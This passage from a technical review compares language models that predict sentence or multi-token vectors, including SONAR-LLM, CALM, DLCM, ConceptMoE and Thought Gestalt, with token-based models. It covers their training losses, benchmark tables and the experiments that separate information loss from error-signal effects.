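However, SONAR supplied the LCM's space of meanings; the core did not discover it. SONAR's encoder splits each sentence into tokens and processes them through 24 layers before averaging, and its decoder writes tokens. Both networks started from a token-based translation model, and their training explicitly pulled the vectors of translations together. OmniSONAR likewise starts from a token-trained language model. The LCM's success therefore shows that such a space is enough for a fair amount of prediction, but not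 that token models use one or that a model would develop one without being made to.

The same fact complicates the test of whether a core needs word-sized units. If it does, a core that handles only whole sentences should have trouble, and the LCM does write less fluently than token models. But SONAR still processes the words before and after the core. The LCM's lower fluency could also come from fragile vectors, diffusion or the loss. *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sentence vectors but trains the core on token predictions passed through the frozen decoder, which helps to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of using sentence-sized units.

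Barrault and colleagues evaluated predicted vectors and finished text, but did not compare the core's hidden states with a token model's. To connect the two kinds of model by stitching, researchers could train a linear converter from a token model's middle-layer state at the end of a sentence to SONAR's vector for the same sentence, then turn the converted vector into text with SONAR's decoder. If this reproduced new sentences accurately, and worked much less well with states from an untrained model, the token model would have to represent the meaning of whole sentences in a form close to SONAR's.

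## SONAR-LLM and other models that mix sentence vectors with tokens

The weaknesses of the Large Concept Model (LCM) could come from its sentence-sized units or from how it was trained to predict them. SONAR-LLM, released in August 2025, keeps the units but changes the training. Several other recent models combine vectors with tokens, with units ranging from two tokens to a whole sentence.

### Training through the frozen decoder

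SONAR-LLM's core is a Transformer with the layer design of Llama 3. It takes the vectors of the sentences so far, $e_1$ to $e_{t-1}$, and outputs a predicted vector $\hat e_t$ for the next one. Dragunov and colleagues pass this vector to SONAR's decoder, which gives a probability to each token of the sentence that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t\sum_i\log p_{\text{dec}}\bigl(s_{t,i}\mid \hat e_t,\,s_{t,<i}\bigr)$$

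Here $s_{t,i}$ is token *i* of sentence *t*, and $s_{t,<i}$ denotes the tokens before it in the same sentence. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the predicted vector and uses it to update the core, while the decoder stays frozen.

When "She laughed." and "She cried." were equally likely, squared error led the LCM to predict the midpoint of their vectors. With the token loss, the best prediction is a vector from which the decoder writes "She" and then gives "laughed" and "cried" a probability of 1/2 each. The average loss on the verb is then 1 bit. If the core predicted the exact vector of "She laughed." and the decoder gave "cried" a probability of 0.01, the average loss would be 3.3 bits. The decoder writes one token at a time and conditions on the tokens so far, so it can produce either sentence from a single vector without blending them.

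The two losses also correct errors differently. For squared error, the correction is proportional to $\hat e_t-e_t$, so an error of a given size counts equally in every direction. For the token loss, it is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\hat e_t}=\sum_i J_{t,i}^{\top}\,(p_{t,i}-y_{t,i})$$

where $p_{t,i}$ lists the decoder's probabilities, $y_{t,i}$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, and $J_{t,i}$ describes how the decoder's scores change when the vector changes. An error that the decoder ignores produces no correction, and one that would change the text can produce a large one. Bolmo's developers had a similar reason for comparing patch vectors after four layers of the core. It matters even more here because SONAR's vectors are so fragile.

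### Stories, summaries and long texts

Dragunov and colleagues trained SONAR-LLM, two LCMs and a token model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They used five sizes, each labelled by the token model's parameter count, from 39 to 900 million. In the 900 million size, SONAR-LLM has only about 700 million trainable parameters because it has no token tables to train, but it also relies on SONAR's large frozen networks. They then trained versions with 1.3 billion parameters on textbooks, Wikipedia and news.

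The first three columns of scores are GPT-4o's ratings, out of 10, of stories continued from two opening sentences. The ROUGE-L scores compare the output with the real next sentence or with a human summary:

| Model | Grammar | Coherence | Plot | Next sentence, ROUGE-L | CNN DailyMail summaries, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token model | 9.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 39.4 | 18.4 |
| SONAR-LLM | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 39.4 | 15.5 |
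| LCM, diffusion | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 31.2 | 10.1 |
| LCM, squared error | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 26.1 | 7.8 |

The summarization results come from the 1.3-billion-parameter models, and the other results come from the 900-million-parameter ones. On XSum, whose news summaries reuse less of the article's wording, SONAR-LLM scored 18.5, the token model 20.2 and the diffusion LCM 12.0.

SONAR-LLM matched the token model on a single next sentence but wrote clearly worse stories. This is probably partly because it trains on the true vectors of earlier sentences but must build a story on its own sentences, so errors can accumulate. Word-overlap scores may also miss mistakes that spoil a story. In one published example, a girl puts a cake in the oven and later takes it "out of the house".

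The diffusion LCM's poor results are surprising because Barrault and colleagues' diffusion models wrote stories almost as coherent as a token model's. Dragunov and colleagues used the same official code but trained smaller models on much less varied text, so part of SONAR-LLM's lead may be because diffusion models are hard to train under those conditions.

Dragunov and colleagues also fitted each model's loss with the formula $L(N)=aN^{-\alpha}+b$, where *N* is the number of trainable parameters and *b* is the limit that the loss approaches. The exponent α was 0.724 for the token model, 0.596 for SONAR-LLM and about 0.52 for both LCMs. Doubling the parameters therefore removes 39% of the token model's loss above its limit, 34% of SONAR-LLM's and about 30% of the LCMs'. They call SONAR-LLM's exponent strong, but its loss at the largest size is already within 0.02 of its limit of 1.70, while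 the token model's limit is 1.04. If the two losses count tokens in the same way, a larger core would not close the gap on this text. The LCMs' limits are not comparable, because their losses measure distances between vectors.

SONAR-LLM should need less computation than a token model for long texts. In a theoretical estimate that counts SONAR's encoder and decoder, the advantage for models with 600 million parameters begins at about 4,096 tokens and grows with length. The estimate assumes sentences of 60 tokens, which is long. With 25-token sentences, the core would process 2.4 times as many vectors, and the part of its computation that grows with the square of their number would be almost six times as large, so the advantage would begin only at longer text lengths.

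### Missing information or a better error signal

Token-level training might help because tokens carry information that the sentence vector lacks, such as exact wording or numbers. This would suggest that a core cannot work well on meanings alone. But tokens might only provide a better-behaved error signal for the same prediction of meaning. The core could then still be predicting meanings, which would be compatible with the semantic-space view.

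The error signal better explains the gap between SONAR-LLM and the squared-error LCM than the extra information in the training tokens does. Neither core receives tokens, and each must output its prediction as a single SONAR vector. The training tokens contain some wording that these vectors lose, but that loss usually produces only a paraphrase, which can hardly account for coherence ratings of 6.0 and 1.3. The diffusion LCM, whose loss uses no tokens, also did better than the squared-error version.

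In an experiment relevant to missing information, Dragunov and colleagues trained the decoder along with the core of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. This lowered the token loss by more than 10% but did not significantly improve summaries. They then fine-tuned this version and the one with a frozen decoder to find a number hidden in a long text and repeat it exactly. The version with the trained decoder succeeded in 41% of cases, compared with 21.6% for the one with the frozen decoder.

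The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the improvement must have come from information already in the input vectors, which the core and the original decoder had failed to turn into the right digits. In the 59% of cases that still failed, the digits may have been missing from the vectors, since Barrault and colleagues had found numbers to be among the most fragile content in SONAR. Missing information may therefore matter for numbers and codes, but the evidence from summaries suggests that it matters much less for ordinary prose.

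In a cleaner experiment, researchers would give the decoder the true vector of the next sentence, record its token probabilities, and train the core to reproduce those probabilities instead of the sentence's actual tokens. The target would then contain nothing that the vector lacks, but the error would still pass through the decoder. If this version performed as well as SONAR-LLM, information missing from the vector could not explain the benefit of token-level training.

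Even then, it would be unclear whether SONAR-LLM's predicted vectors represent sentence meanings. Its loss does not require them to lie near the vector of any real sentence, so the core could learn to produce unusual vectors that still make the decoder output the right probabilities. The distance between predicted and true vectors would help settle this, but Dragunov and colleagues did not report it.

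### Four tokens in one vector

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, tested vectors that lose almost no information. Their model, CALM, cuts text into groups of a fixed number of tokens, usually four, regardless of where words or phrases end. A small encoder compresses each group into a vector of 128 numbers, and a decoder recovers more than 99.9% of the tokens from these vectors. A Transformer then predicts the next vector.

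A vector can reconstruct its tokens accurately and still be hard for a model to learn to predict. Ten numbers were enough to reconstruct four tokens, but a slight error in those numbers could produce unrelated text, much as with SONAR. Shao and colleagues therefore used more numbers than reconstruction required and trained the encoder and decoder with added noise and randomly hidden tokens. In a smaller test model, these measures raised the final language-modelling score from 3.99 to 4.70.

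CALM avoids averages without using diffusion or a token loss. Its prediction step starts from random noise, so it can produce different vectors for the same text. Training compares several of these samples with the true vector *y*, using the energy score, for which higher is better:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\lVert x'-x''\rVert^{\alpha}-2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^{\alpha}$$

The samples *x*, *x*′ and *x*″ are independent. The first term favours varied samples and the second favours samples close to the truth. Suppose again that "She laughed." is (1, 0), "She cried." is (0, 1) and both are equally likely. With α = 1, a model that produces each vector half the time scores −0.71 on average, and one that always produces the midpoint scores −1.41. With α = 2, both score −1. The whole formula then reduces to

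$$S=-2\,\lVert m-y\rVert^{2}$$

where *m* is the average of the model's samples, so the spread of the samples no longer matters. This is the LCM's averaging problem again. When Shao and colleagues changed α from 1 to 2, the test model's score fell from 4.70 to 0. The result supports the error-signal explanation, because a loss computed only on vectors worked well as long as it could distinguish a choice between two outcomes from their average.

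CALM gives no probabilities, only samples, so Shao and colleagues used a score called BrierLM, which they calculated from how often samples match the real text and how often they match each other. For ordinary token models it agrees closely with the usual loss. Higher is better:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁰ operations) | Compute per generated token (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
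| Token model, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| Token model, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Token model, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

CALM needs many more parameters than token models to reach a given score, but less computation for each generated token. It also seems to save less training compute as it gets larger. The largest CALM scores about as well as a token model trained with the same compute would, based on interpolation between the medium and large token models.

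CALM did worse than a token model and used more computation when each vector represented only one token. This suggests that predicting a continuous vector is harder in itself than choosing a token from a vocabulary, since neither grouping nor lost information can explain the result.

Another experiment changed the Transformer's input. CALM normally converts each predicted vector back into four tokens, looks up their token vectors and compresses them into one input. This gave a BrierLM score of 4.70 in the test model. Feeding the predicted vector in directly gave 3.25, and combining both inputs gave 4.40. The predicted vectors contain practically everything about the tokens, so Shao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the Transformer's difficulty in unpacking such a compact vector.

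Tokens may therefore help by presenting the same information in a more usable form, a possibility that neither explanation of SONAR-LLM's results covers. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because the input tokens passed through a two-layer network and the vector through a single linear layer. CALM's vectors also represent meaning poorly. Its encoder processes each group of tokens without the surrounding text, so "bank" contributes the same information whether that text is about a river or a city. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their training puts little emphasis on semantic structure and suggest that vectors organised by meaning might work better.

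### Learned groups of tokens

Other models learn where to divide the text. *Dynamic Large Concept Models* (2025) describes DLCM, which applies H-Net's boundary rule to tokens instead of bytes. DLCM averages the encoder's states in each group of tokens into one "concept" and processes the concepts in a large core. A decoder then predicts individual tokens. In the paper's illustration, "The cat sat on the mat" becomes "The cat", "sat on" and "the mat". With an average of four tokens per concept, DLCM scored 2.69% higher over 12 benchmarks than a token model that used the same amount of computation at inference.

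Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptMoE*, object that DLCM had twice as many parameters as the token model in such comparisons. Their own model is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its feed-forward parts for each input. They can use the computation saved by merging tokens to run more of these parts at a time, without adding parameters. With total parameters and computation held equal, except for some of the attention computation, merging tokens improved language results by 0.9 points and long-context results by 2.3 points. The gain reached 5.5 points when they converted an already trained model, but that version also ran some middle layers repeatedly, so merging may not be the main cause.

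"Concept" is too strong a word for these groups of tokens. Huang and colleagues describe a boundary as a "significant semantic shift", but they also say that the rule merges tokens that are easy to predict. In one of their examples, the model learns to merge "Simple and easy-to-" with "understand picture", which is predictable but hardly a single concept. H-Net's boundaries had the same ambiguity.

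The results still suggest that a core can work on units longer than a token without doing worse, even when it has no extra parameters to compensate. *One Model, Multiple Compute Budgets* (2026) goes further by training one shared core on groups of several average lengths, so the core cannot specialise in one size of unit. But in all these designs, the outer layers still process every token. ConceptMoE adds the core's output to the token states instead of replacing them, so details of individual words can bypass the core.

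*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) compares adding concept-level layers with adding more token-level ones. With the width of the hidden states fixed, adding token-level layers did not steadily improve performance, which fell markedly at 22 layers, while the advantage of the model with concept-level layers kept growing. But ordinary token models often have 32 layers or more, so the decline probably comes more from this model's narrow hidden states than from its use of tokens.

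### Sentence states learned from later tokens

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) introduces Thought Gestalt (TG), a model built to test whether useful sentence vectors can emerge from ordinary next-token prediction. None of the models discussed above tests this. TG has no separate sentence encoder and no loss on the vectors themselves.

TG is a 12-layer Transformer that processes one sentence at a time. While it predicts the tokens of a sentence, half of its layers attend to the earlier tokens of that sentence, and the other half attend to a memory of up to 40 vectors, one for each previous sentence. An end marker follows the last word. The model takes the hidden state at that marker after layer 7 and turns it into the sentence's own memory vector:

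$$m_t=W\,h_{\text{end}}^{(7)}$$

The matrix *W* is learned. The vector for "The cats slept." then enters the memory, and the model can no longer access the words. When the model predicts a later sentence badly, training traces the error back through the memory and adjusts the weights that produced the earlier vectors. The vectors therefore come to contain information that helps predict later tokens.

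Borazjanizadeh and McClelland compared TG with a model of the GPT-2 design on small samples of Wikipedia. Both had about 85 million parameters, not counting the token tables. The table shows perplexity, for which lower is better:

| Training tokens | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with sentence markers | TG | TG with 25-token spans | GPT-2 with summary positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 38.1 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 38.9 | 48.3 |
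| 30 million | 30.9 | 30.3 | 29.8 | 32.0 | 40.6 |
| 50 million | 24.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 31.9 |

GPT-2 would need an estimated 5–8% more text to match TG. In a separate series of smaller models, the estimate is 33–42% more parameters. Some of TG's advantage comes from marking where sentences begin and end. GPT-2 with these markers did better than TG on 20 million tokens, and on 50 million the markers accounted for 0.3 of TG's improvement of 0.8.

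TG did worse than plain GPT-2 when its sentences were replaced with spans of 25 tokens, the average sentence length. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland infer that sentences make better units of memory because they are coherent. However, when a span starts mid-sentence, the model also can't attend directly to the words just before it, which are especially useful for predicting the span's first words. Longer spans, which create fewer of these cuts, did better. Letting each span attend directly to the last few tokens of the previous one would show how much of the drop in performance comes from the cuts.

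In the last column, GPT-2 could attend to earlier sentences only through the states at their end markers. This resembles TG's memory, but each GPT-2 layer received the marker's state from its own depth, so the early layers had only partly processed summaries. TG's early layers receive a vector that has already passed through seven layers. The large difference in perplexity suggests that a sentence state can usefully replace the words only after considerable processing.

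One experiment kept the sentence states but stopped later errors from adjusting the weights that produced them, which is the closest any experiment came to removing the states. With 30 million training tokens, this raised the perplexity from 29.8 to 35.0, well above GPT-2's 30.9. The model evidently does not form a good summary of the sentence at the end marker unless it is trained to. Taking the vector from the last layer instead of the seventh gave a perplexity of 30.3. The semantic-space view predicts a difference in this direction, since the last layers should be preparing tokens, but the difference is small.

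Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also tested whether the model stores relations or only word order. After "The son of Michael is John.", the prompt "The father of John is" should continue with "Michael", but a model that copies the earlier pattern will output "John". As the training text grew from 12 to 50 million tokens, TG's preference for the wrong name fell from about 12:1 to about 3:1, while GPT-2's grew at first and then fell only slightly. TG was less confident than GPT-2 when the prompt repeated the original sentence, so part of its advantage may come from being worse at copying.

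BLT left open whether a core has to store its results in units as small as those it runs on, and TG partly answers this. TG runs at every token but stores each earlier sentence as a single vector, and it predicts text slightly better than a model that keeps every token. SONAR-LLM also stores sentences as single vectors, but its core has to predict the whole next sentence in one step, and its decoder has no access to earlier sentences. Its weaker stories may therefore come more from predicting whole sentences at once than from storing them as vectors. The two models differ in too many other ways to be sure, and TG's largest training set, 50 million tokens, was thousands of times smaller than those of the 7-billion-parameter models.
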